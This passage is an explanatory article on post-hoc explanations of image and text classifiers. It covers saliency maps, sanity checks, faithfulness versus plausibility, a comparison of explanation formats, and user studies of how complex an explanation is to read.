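# Explanations of image and text classifiers: choosing a format and testing whether a saliency map reflects the model

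## Explaining one decision of a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed set of categories. Most modern image and text classifiers are neural networks, which do far more arithmetic than a person can follow. Researchers have therefore devised methods that explain a single answer after the classifier has given it. For an image, these methods usually produce a saliency map, a heatmap over the photograph in which bright spots mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most. For a text, they colour the words in the same way. The number that determines the colour of each pixel or word is called its attribution.

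Some of these maps look much like the output of a program that involves no classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used three photographs and the image network Inception v3 to compare maps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks where a picture changes sharply. An edge detector uses no training data, and its output depends only on the photograph. The closest match came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which send a signal backwards through the network and discard the negative parts on the way. The researchers also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. For guided backpropagation and one of its variants, the new maps looked like the old ones.

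A saliency map that resembles an edge drawing can still be accurate, because the classifier may depend on outlines. But people expect the evidence for "dog" to be roughly where the dog's outline is, so an edge drawing looks like a sensible explanation to them even if it doesn't reflect the model. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a saliency method whose maps can resemble edge drawings, and for that reason reports a check on 100 photographs. The maps changed substantially when random numbers replaced the network's learned parameters.

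### What a classifier computes

A network receives its input as a list of numbers. A grey photograph has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour photograph has three. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum. In a convolutional layer, the standard kind for images, each unit receives only a small patch of the image, and the layer applies the same weights to every patch.

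Between the weighted sums, the network applies a non-linear function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a non-linear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and a pixel's effect could not depend on the values of the other pixels.

The last layer produces one score per category, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Explanation methods usually start from the logit because a category's probability also depends on the logits of the other categories. Suppose a photograph gets a logit of 2 for "husky" and 1 for "wolf", the only two categories. Softmax gives the husky a probability of 73%. If a change in the background lowers the wolf logit to −1, the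 husky's probability rises to 95%, although its logit is still 2. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose logits over probabilities for this reason when they generated pictures typical of a category.

The weights start out as random numbers. During training, an algorithm runs labelled examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct category tends to score higher. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and its top-scoring category was wrong for 39.7% of validation photographs. Training doesn't change a network's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers, so whatever the network has learned is stored in its weights.

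For text, software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give two reasons for not using whole words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not mark word boundaries with spaces, and the number of different words keeps growing with the amount of text (a little faster than the square root of its length), so every fixed vocabulary misses some. A common procedure, byte-pair encoding, uses the statistics of letter sequences to build a vocabulary of pieces that can combine into unfamiliar words. The network computes with each token's embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that training adjusts along with the other weights. An explanation that colours words therefore has to reduce each token's list to one number, and a word split into two tokens may get two colours.

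### The gradient

Many saliency methods build on the gradient, which lists, for each number in the input, the rate at which the logit would change if that number changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. The simplest case is a classifier whose logit is a weighted sum, S(x) = w·x + b. A small increase in pixel i changes the logit by the weight wᵢ times that increase, so the gradient is the same list of weights for every image.

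In a deep network, the gradient differs from one input to the next. For example, a classifier of two-pixel images might compute the logit S = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5·x₂. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4, the ReLU's input is positive, so the gradient is 2 for the first pixel and −1.5 for the second. If the first pixel is darkened to 0.3, the ReLU outputs zero, and the gradient becomes 0 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. The weights are the same, but small changes to the first pixel now have no effect on the logit.

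Simonyan and colleagues displayed the gradient as an image. They computed it in a single backward pass through the network, dropped the signs, and set each pixel's brightness to the largest of its three colour values. A small change to a bright pixel affects the score more than the same change to a dim one. The map describes only the effects of small changes, so treating a bright pixel as a piece of evidence goes a little beyond what the map shows.

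Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique on another kind of classifier in 2010. After 2013, researchers multiplied the gradient by the input, averaged it over noisy copies of the image, summed it along a path from a black image, or removed its negative parts, which made the maps cleaner. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts that researchers compared these methods by looking at the maps, since nobody had correct explanations to measure them against. The sanity checks of 2018 departed from that practice, and researchers have disputed both the methods and the checks since.

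### One decision or the whole model

A saliency map is a local explanation, meaning it concerns one output for one input, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds. In addition to saliency maps, they used an algorithm to search for an artificial image with a high logit for a chosen category. The resulting image shows some of what the network has learned about that category in general. A saliency map of one husky photograph does not support such a general conclusion, because the snow may have mattered only in that photograph.

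Saliency maps are also post-hoc, meaning that they are computed after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for readable models wherever much depends on the decision. She reasons that an explanation that completely matched the model's computation would itself be the model, making the original unnecessary. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its reader cannot tell where. She also shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the category "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, so a reader who sees only the husky map will take it as a reason for that category, even though it would support "transverse flute"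 equally well.

Readable models are harder to find for images and text than for tables of data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, say that a linear model with five to ten features might do in medicine but is unsuitable for text. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) adds that constraints on a model's design can lower its accuracy. Rudin denies that this loss is inevitable, though she grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat readability by design as a claim that needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, a set of weights by which some text models combine information from different tokens. Researchers took it for a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that view.

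Rudin's argument from imperfection also proves less than it may seem to, because an explanation that leaves out most of a computation can still correctly answer a narrow question, such as whether the snow affected the decision.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it reflects what the model's output depends on. Its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can have either without the other.

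Suppose a classifier that separates huskies from other dogs has learned to rely on snow, because every husky in its training photographs stood in snow and no other dog did. It correctly labels a new photograph of a husky in a snowy field. One explanation method colours the snow. This map is faithful to the network, but a dog breeder would find it absurd. Another method colours the face and pointed ears. The breeder would find this map plausible, but it is wrong about the network, which would have given the same answer for a dachshund in that field. If the developers then retrained the network on photographs with varied backgrounds until it relied on the face, the second map would become faithful as well as plausible, although the map itself had not changed.

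Ribeiro and colleagues trained a real classifier of this sort to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 named snow or the background as a feature it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. This time, three trusted the classifier and 25 named the snow. The sample is small, and no control group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the shift may come from the second look. Unlike everyday users, the researchers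 knew what a correct explanation should show, because they had chosen the training photographs to link wolves with snow.

Unless we already know how the model works, human approval of an explanation is poor evidence that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge whether an explanation fits the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Checking a saliency map against a box drawn around the dog has the same problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a map can match the box perfectly while the model relies on something outside it.

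An explanation can help users without reflecting how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations would go with correct answers, but the coloured tokens would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answers.

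The same two authors expect no method to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the existing measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

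### Uses that need faithfulness, and a minimum requirement

Debugging is the plainest case for faithful explanations. It often means finding a shortcut, a cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned from the raw posts, including headers and author names. For the other, the researchers had removed many such cues by hand. The classifier trained on raw posts was more accurate on further posts from the same collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about religion and atheism (57.3% against 69.0%). Someone relying on ordinary accuracy testing would have picked the worse classifier, but people with no training in machine learning usually picked the better one after seeing which words each relied on. In a second experiment, such people marked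 words for deletion. Three rounds of this took under 11 minutes of work per finished classifier and greatly improved performance on the web pages. A method that highlighted theological terms regardless of what the classifier did would have produced better-looking explanations but hidden the fault.

Faithfulness matters more when an audit concerns decisions about people. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. Rudin discusses a dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that a fitted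 model can reproduce another model's outputs from different inputs. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS could produce such scores without using race. Her objection does not address whether the scores were fair.

All these uses require at least that an explanation change when the model changes in a way that matters to the question asked. In the invented husky case, retraining shifted the network's reliance from the snow to the face. A method that draws the same map of a photograph before and after retraining cannot help anyone tell the two networks apart. Adebayo and colleagues use the term "invariances" for changes to the model or the data that don't alter a method's output. They reject a method for a task if one of its invariances conflicts with what the task needs. For example, if explanations of a network's diagnoses from CT scans stayed the same after training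 on randomly assigned diagnoses, they would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

The researchers tested for such invariances by randomizing weights or labels. For one network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps with trained and random weights. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports a partial failure of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, in a classifier of crop diseases. A map that doesn't depend on the weights may be useful to someone studying what a network's architecture alone does to an image, but not to someone debugging the model.

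A method must pass the sanity checks, but Sarpong and Commey stress that it can pass them and still be uninformative. An extreme example would be a program that seeds a random number generator with a network's weights and colours the pixels with the output. Its maps would change whenever the network changed, but they wouldn't explain anything about the network's decisions.

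## Choosing a format: heatmaps, highlighted words, examples, concepts and rules

An explanation can be right or wrong about a model only if its parts have a definite meaning, and that meaning depends on the format. Each format divides the evidence into units, such as pixels, words or training examples, and gives the reader one kind of information about each unit. It leaves out anything that can't be expressed this way. For example, a heatmap over a photograph of a bird can highlight the beak but can't show that the model relied on the beak being yellow.

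This section compares the formats using two inputs. The first is an imaginary photograph of a bird on a branch, which a network labels "hornbill". The second is the film review "it is such a fantastic movie". In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) gave this review to a classifier based on BERT, a widely used language network. They coloured tokens that supported a positive classification green and tokens that counted against it red.

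### Heatmaps over pixels and regions

The meaning of a colour in a pixel heatmap depends on the method. A gradient map shows how strongly small changes to each pixel affect the logit, and anyone with access to the network can check it by slightly changing a bright pixel and a dim one and comparing the effects. Other methods compute the logit for the photograph and for a baseline, often a black image, and divide the difference among the pixels. A pixel can receive a large share of that difference even if its gradient is zero. A reader who doesn't know the method therefore can't tell what evidence would show that the map is wrong.

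Region heatmaps colour whole patches. Some methods cut the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Others, including Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, use the coarse grid of a late convolutional layer. If a method scores patches by hiding them, a bright patch means that covering it with grey lowers the logit. The map cannot separate two things inside one patch, such as a bird's eye and the base of its beak.

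Both kinds of heatmap show where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map of the hornbill photograph is bright over the beak, the network may have relied on the beak's colour, curve, size or sharp edge against the sky, and the map could look the same in each case. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) calls the difficulty of connecting pixels to objects and their properties the semantic-pixel gap. Some evidence has no location. *Why Should I Trust You?* mentions a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", a behaviour that no selection of superpixels can explain.

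### Highlighted words, excerpts and LIME

Highlighted words carry a score each, usually with a sign. LIME, the method that revealed the snow behind the wolves, is a common way to compute such scores. It needs only the classifier's outputs, and for a text it works as follows:

1. It makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy z and records the probability f(z) of the category in question.
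3. It gives each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. It selects at most K words and looks for the weighted sum g that best imitates the classifier, by minimizing Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))². Here z′ is a list with a 1 for every word still present and a 0 for every deleted word.

The weights in g are the words' scores. For photographs, LIME greys out superpixels instead of deleting words. The explanation implies that the classifier behaves like the weighted sum g on inputs close to this one, which is false if g predicts the classifier's outputs badly on the altered copies. *Why Should I Trust You?* suggests measuring this error and showing it to the user.

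Such scores can quickly expose a fault. For the classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

Word scores do badly when words act together, as in a negation. Imagine a classifier that gives a review 3 points if it contains "fantastic" without "not", −2 points if it contains both words, and 0 points otherwise. For a review with both words, LIME can learn from four versions: both words present, only one of them, or neither. If all four count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum (with a constant of 1.25) gives "fantastic" +0.5 and "not" −2.5. A reader would conclude that "fantastic" hardly matters and that "not" is a bad sign wherever it occurs, although "fantastic" alone is worth 3 points and "not" alone has no effect.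 The fitted sum is wrong by 1.25 points on every version, but the colours don't show this, because they would be the same for a classifier that simply added 0.5 for "fantastic" and subtracted 2.5 for "not".

An excerpt, also called a rationale, is a selection of words without scores. It usually implies that the selected words are enough for the classifier to reach its answer, which is false if the classifier answers differently when given only the excerpt. For the film review, the classifier might give the same answer from "fantastic movie" alone. An excerpt can keep "not fantastic" together, but it doesn't show how the two words combine, which word counted more, or what evidence favored a different answer.

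### Training examples and prototypes

Instead of marking the input, an explanation can show similar inputs from the training data. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, wrote a program called ExMatchina for this purpose. It takes the activations A (the outputs of a layer's units) at the last convolutional layer and finds the training examples t with the highest cosine similarity to the input x:

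cos(A(x), A(t)) = A(x)·A(t) / (‖A(x)‖ ‖A(t)‖)

Strictly, this implies only that no other training example resembles the input more at that layer. That is almost always true, because the program searches for exactly those examples. Readers are likely to draw the stronger conclusion that the network answered "hornbill" because it had learned from these three hornbills. Testing that would require retraining the network without them. The examples also don't show which shared feature mattered. If all three birds sit on branches, it may have been the branch. Because the examples come from the training data, they can also expose private information.

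Some networks learn a set of prototypes, which are regions of training images, and compute their answer from how closely patches of a new image match them. The explanation "this beak looks like that beak, which added so much to the score" is false if the patches match because of something other than the beak. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) write in *FaCT* that such networks often give unfaithful explanations, because people still can't interpret the part that extracts the features being compared.

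### Named concepts and counterfactuals

A concept explanation gives a number to a named property, such as +2.7 for "wings", implying that the property contributed that much to the score. Many methods represent a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, which they find by comparing inputs that have the property with inputs that lack it. The explanation can be false because the direction represents something other than its name, such as yellow things in general rather than yellow beaks, or because the model's answer doesn't depend on the direction.

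An explanation that uses a fixed list of named concepts cannot show a property missing from the list. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the concepts in their networks with a standard set of human annotations, they found concepts that the annotations missed, such as a ship's mast. Their network computes each logit only from its concepts, so the concepts' contributions add up to the logit. In one example, a concept named "yellow" supplies 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". This percentage measures how much the concept contributed, but people must still look at pictures to decide whether "yellow" is the right name for it.

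A counterfactual is an edited input together with the model's answer to it. It shows how a change to the input would have changed the answer. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, gives the example of a hiring study in which otherwise identical CVs carried the name John or Jennifer. For the film review, the edit might replace "fantastic" with "tedious". For the bird, it might turn the beak red without changing its shape, which separates the effect of colour from that of shape in a way a heatmap cannot.

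A counterfactual explanation makes the easiest claim to check, since anyone can run the edited input through the classifier. Many methods look for the smallest edit that changes the answer, in which case finding a smaller one also refutes the explanation. But one counterfactual doesn't show how the classifier weighed the rest of the input or how many other edits would have worked. A clumsy edit may also change more than intended.

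### Rules and sentences

A rule states a condition under which the answer stays the same. The best-known kind is the anchor, which *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) defines as a set of constraints on the input. For the film review, an anchor might be "if the text contains 'fantastic', the answer is 'positive'". *MAnchors* (2025) gives the two usual measures, precision and coverage. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same answer as the original, and coverage is the share of possible inputs the rule applies to. The search looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that very probably reach a chosen precision. In an example from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), a rule requiring four words predicts a positive verdict on a restaurant review with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

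A rule with a stated precision of 95% is false if the classifier gives a different answer for more than 5% of the inputs that satisfy the rule. The test result depends on where those inputs come from. If the program that generates variants of the film review rarely inserts "not", the rule about "fantastic" will pass even though it has hardly been tested on negations. Rules can at least express interactions, such as "not" and "fantastic" together giving "negative".

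An anchor doesn't show how much each condition matters. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) notes that anchors can become complicated, or apply to very few cases, when an input lies close to the boundary between two answers. Anchors for different inputs can also contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) generated anchors for every validation example in three tabular datasets (income, reoffending and loans) and found conflicting rules for every dataset and model. Two conflicting rules can both still reach their stated precision if the inputs they both cover are rare.

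Sentences are the most flexible format, since they can express negation, comparison and doubt. But a fluent sentence may contain no claim that anyone can check, and this problem is especially serious when a model explains its own reasons. A more limited use of sentences is to describe a saliency map in words. Readers then need to check both whether the sentence matches the map and whether the map reflects the model.

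*Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) compared four ways to present the same word scores: a heatmap, an excerpt, sentences from fixed templates, and sentences written by the language model GPT-3.5. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics guessed the classifier's answers from a text and one of these explanations. They rated GPT-3.5's sentences the most helpful and the easiest to understand. These sentences also led to the most accurate guesses on film reviews, but not on news articles. However, GPT-3.5 sometimes changed the content, once changing a reviewer's "good premise" to "bad premise". Its sentences also cast doubt on some of the classifier's wrong answers, although its task was only to describe the scores. The template sentences avoided such errors by design but were rated less helpful.

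### What people prefer

Ratings of this kind had already favoured different formats for different data. In the largest of these comparisons, Jeyakumar and colleagues asked participants on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick the better of two explanations. Each question showed an input, the network's answer and explanations from two randomly chosen methods. The inputs were small photographs, tweets, one-second recordings of spoken words and electrical recordings of heartbeats. The researchers discarded participants who answered too quickly or failed too many control questions, which left 4,970 responses from 455 people.

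Each percentage is how often participants chose a method when it was one of the two options. Random choices would give about 50%, and the 95% confidence intervals extend at most 5.3 points either way.

| Method | Format | Photographs | Tweets | Speech | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExMatchina | Similar training examples | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| LIME | Highlighted regions or words | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
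| SHAP | Scores for parts of the input | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Region heatmap | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Saliency map | Gradient heatmap | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Anchor | Rule | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |

Examples did best on everything except tweets, where the nearest training examples often seemed unrelated to the input. For tweets, LIME's coloured words usually matched people's sense of which words were positive or negative. Anchors did worst on tweets, and some consisted of a neutral word such as "with". LIME and anchors also gave different explanations when rerun on the same input, but participants couldn't notice this because they saw only one result at a time.

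These choices measure whether an explanation seems plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. Jeyakumar and colleagues observe that a heatmap may mark the sky around an aeroplane because the sky matters most to the network. People would rather see the aeroplane marked, so they pass over the faithful explanation. An explanation by example, such as three photographs of other aeroplanes, looks sensible whether the network relied on wings or on sky. The researchers therefore warn against reading their ranking as proof that any method is superior. It shows which explanations appeal to people without training in machine learning.

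### Tokens, sentences, shapes or concepts

Within a format, the choice of unit also changes the explanation. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) argue that single tokens are often too small a unit for longer texts, because highlighted tokens lose their context and are scattered across the page. They scored whole sentences instead, for example by adding up each sentence's token scores. They then trained the same network twice from different random starting weights. The two versions gave equivalent answers, and their explanations agreed more about the most important sentences than about the most important tokens.

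They also asked people to assign texts to the correct category using highlighted words or highlighted sentences. People were more accurate with sentences and took about the same time or less. The classifiers were nearly always right, so the researchers treat this as almost the same task as guessing the classifier's answer. But a highlighted sentence can help a reader understand a review even if it had little effect on the classifier's output. Larger units also hide detail. For example, "it is such a fantastic movie" is a single sentence, so it would get one score that doesn't show which words mattered.

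A heatmap shows where in an image the evidence lies but not what it is, and recent methods try to add that information. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) breaks a photograph into nested shapes, such as small circles and large elongated structures. It covers different combinations of shapes with grey and estimates each shape's average effect on the logit. It can report the result as a heatmap or as a sentence, for instance that a large elongated structure supports the answer. In a study, 43 people found its explanations the most interpretable in 60.1% of trials, against 24.6% and 15.2% for two alternatives. The researchers expect it to do less well where a network relies on fine texture.

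*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) produces a separate map for each named concept, such as "yellow beak". A language model proposes visual properties for each category, and a segmentation program finds them in photographs. Each concept's weight is the relative fall in the category's probability after the method blanks out the concept's region. If blanking out the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 90% to 30%, the weight is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or about 0.67. In a study, 58 people matched a highlighted concept to the correct description out of five in 72% of cases, compared with 58% and 34% for two older concept methods.

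Both methods did well in tests that remove or restore pixels in order of importance, which is evidence that they find the regions that matter to the model. The evidence is weaker for the names given to those regions, such as "elongated" or "yellow beak". Covering an elongated shape with grey removes its colour and texture along with its outline, and blanking out a beak removes both its yellow colour and its curve. The tests therefore show that the region matters, but not which of its properties made the difference. A counterfactual photograph with a red beak would test whether the yellow matters.

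Interactive displays let users make such tests themselves. Panigrahi and colleagues showed 24 people mock-up explanations of bird identification as heatmaps, concept scores and prototypes. Each came in a static version and three interactive ones, which let participants filter out less important parts, point at a part to see its name or location, or edit the bird and watch the explanation change. Participants preferred the version with names and locations to the static one and found that it made connecting pixels with bird parts easier. Editing allowed 64 versions of each bird. Twelve participants found it overwhelming, but 20 found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning more broadly. The static concept scores had confused 16 participants, some of whom used the edits to work out what the scores meant. Because the explanations were mock-ups, the study could test how people read them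 but not whether they were faithful.

### Matching the format to the question

The most practical guide to choosing a format starts with what the user wants to know. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers of AI products and collected questions that users ask. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) matched the questions to explanation methods, using surveys of the field and feedback from five data scientists and researchers. It presents the matches as suggestions, not as results of a test of which format works best. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) adds that the purpose also matters, because approximate rules or similar cases may be enough for predicting what a model will do, while diagnosing a fault may require a chain of causes.

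For images and text, it helps to divide the guide's single question, "why this answer?", into several, because some users want to know which property mattered and a heatmap doesn't show that.

| User's question | Suitable format | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the evidence? | Pixel or region heatmap | The beak is bright | Whether colour or shape mattered |
| Which words counted? | Highlighted words or an excerpt | "fantastic" is green | How the words work together |
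| Which property counted? | Named concepts | "yellow beak" has a high score | Properties that are not on the list |
| Which known cases are similar? | Training examples or prototypes | Three other hornbills | Which shared feature mattered |
| Why not B, or what would make it B? | Counterfactual | A red beak changes the answer | Other edits that would also work |
| What keeps the answer the same? | Rule | Any review with "fantastic" is positive | Inputs that the rule doesn't cover |
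| What happens if I change this? | A new run on the edited input | "not" added to the review | Changes that nobody has tried |
| How does the model work in general? | Rules or concept scores from many inputs | Beak colour matters for most hornbills | Exceptions in single cases |
| Can I have it in plain words? | Sentences based on one of the other formats | "The answer rests mainly on 'fantastic'" | Whether the underlying explanation is faithful |

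## How complex an explanation is, to read and to compute

Even in a suitable format, an explanation can be unusable because it is too hard to read or to compute. An explanation that is easy to read may be hard to compute, and vice versa. A person can apply a rule with two conditions in a few seconds, but a rule with forty may take more time than the decision justifies. Finding a short rule that guarantees a network's answer can take a computer hours for one small image.

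### Cognitive chunks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the reader's side in terms of cognitive chunks, the basic units of an explanation. A chunk can be much larger than a unit of the input. A heatmap over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 attributions, but someone who sees "the beak and a bit of the branch" is handling two chunks. They suggest that five properties of the chunks affect how useful an explanation is:

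- **Form.** Chunks may be raw features such as pixels, features with a meaning ("chair" for a collection of pixels), or prototypes.
- **Number.** More chunks presumably mean more work, but a prototype holds much more information than a single feature, so people may not cope with equal numbers of both.
- **Structure.** Rules and hierarchies can limit how much a reader has to process at once, for example by defining a new unit and then using it in the rest of the explanation.
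- **Interaction.** Chunks that simply add up may be easier to follow than chunks that change each other's effect, as "not" does with "fantastic".
- **Uncertainty.** Some explanations come with probabilities, which people may or may not understand.

Doshi-Velez and Kim offer these as hypotheses for experiments. They add that what counts as one chunk depends on the reader's expertise. A birdwatcher sees a hornbill's casque, the growth on top of its beak, as one chunk, while someone else sees a shape, a colour and a position. The reader's available time also matters, since a doctor at a bedside has much less than a scientist studying a large dataset.

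### Rules about aliens' meals and medicines

Researchers can test several of these hypotheses by timing people as they use different kinds of explanations. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) did this with decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. One line might read "if the alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny, then spices, or vegetables and grains". The researchers told participants that a machine learning system had studied aliens and worked out what each one liked to eat. In a parallel version, the system had worked out which medicines suited each alien's symptoms. Nobody knows what aliens like, so participants had to rely on the rules. An on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as grains and which drugs as antibiotics.

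Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they read observations about an alien and chose a meal or medicine that the rules would recommend. In verification, they judged whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, one observation changed, and they had to say whether this affected the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation.

Separate experiments varied three kinds of complexity:

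- **Length.** The rules had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output.
- **New concepts.** The rules contained 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, each a combination of conditions. An explicit concept had a name and a defining line, such as "windy" for "coughing or checking the news", and later lines used the name. An implicit concept had no name, and the rules spelled out the whole combination wherever it was needed.
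- **Repetition.** Each condition appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

The researchers recruited 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each of six experiments, 900 in all. They kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and spent no more than five minutes on any question. The results therefore describe people who could already do the task reasonably well.

Participants took around 20 seconds longer to answer correctly with five new concepts than with one, and around 10 seconds longer with the longest rules than with the shortest. Repetition added a few seconds at most, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. Counterfactual questions took between 9 and 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and participants got more of them wrong.

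Participants were slower with named concepts than with spelled-out ones, by 8 seconds in the meal version and 13 seconds in the medicine version. Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to help, since they break a long condition into smaller steps. They suggest that readers have to look at two lines for a named concept, its definition and its use, but only one long line for a spelled-out concept. Highlighting the relevant terms might remove the difference, but they didn't test this.

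*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier version of the study by the same group, with verification questions only. They recruited 600 people and kept 452 of them. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for both studies.

| Change to the rules | 2018, meals | 2018, medicines | 2019, meals | 2019, medicines |
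|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more output term per line | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

New concepts slowed people down in both studies, and so did naming those concepts. The effect of length is less certain. In the earlier study, lengthening the explanation from 2 lines to 10 added nearly half a minute, about as much as adding four new concepts. The change of tasks may account for part of the difference between the studies.

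Part of the added burden of a new concept may also come from the experiments' design. Participants needed every new concept to reach the answer, but they could skip most of the other lines once they had found the one that applied. So the experiments partly compare material people must read with material they can skim.

Participants' difficulty ratings in the 2019 study mostly followed their response times. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish faster, so they may dislike explanations that slow them down.

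### From rules to heatmaps

Most of these numbers don't transfer to heatmaps. The participants looked up conditions and followed them to an answer, but a heatmap has no lines to look up, and nobody reads its pixels one at a time. Lage and colleagues ask whether the trade-offs would change for inputs with very many dimensions. They also wrote the rules by hand, so there was no model for the explanations to be faithful to. Finally, people who look at a photograph of a bird already have opinions about where the evidence should be, whereas the experiments used aliens to keep such opinions out.

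New concepts probably also make explanations built from named concepts harder to follow. "Yellow beak" needs no definition, but readers have to look at the picture again to find out what a label like "large elongated structure" refers to. People were slow to answer counterfactual questions, which ask about the effect of a change, even with the complete rules in front of them. They may struggle more with a heatmap, which contains no rules. Highlighted words fall somewhere in between. A word that occurs five times in a review gets five coloured marks, but the findings on repetition suggest that this does little harm. Both studies also coloured words in their rules, but to distinguish conditions (blue) from outputs (orange) rather than to show how much each word mattered.

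### The limit of about 32 concepts

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tests explanations made of visual concepts. It uses a weighted sum of concepts to explain the answers of a network that sorts photographs into types of scene. For one photograph, the explanation of "bedroom" lists 37 concepts, starting with bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5) and sky (+1.3) and ending with flower (−0.1). The reader has to check which of these things are in the photograph and add up their weights.

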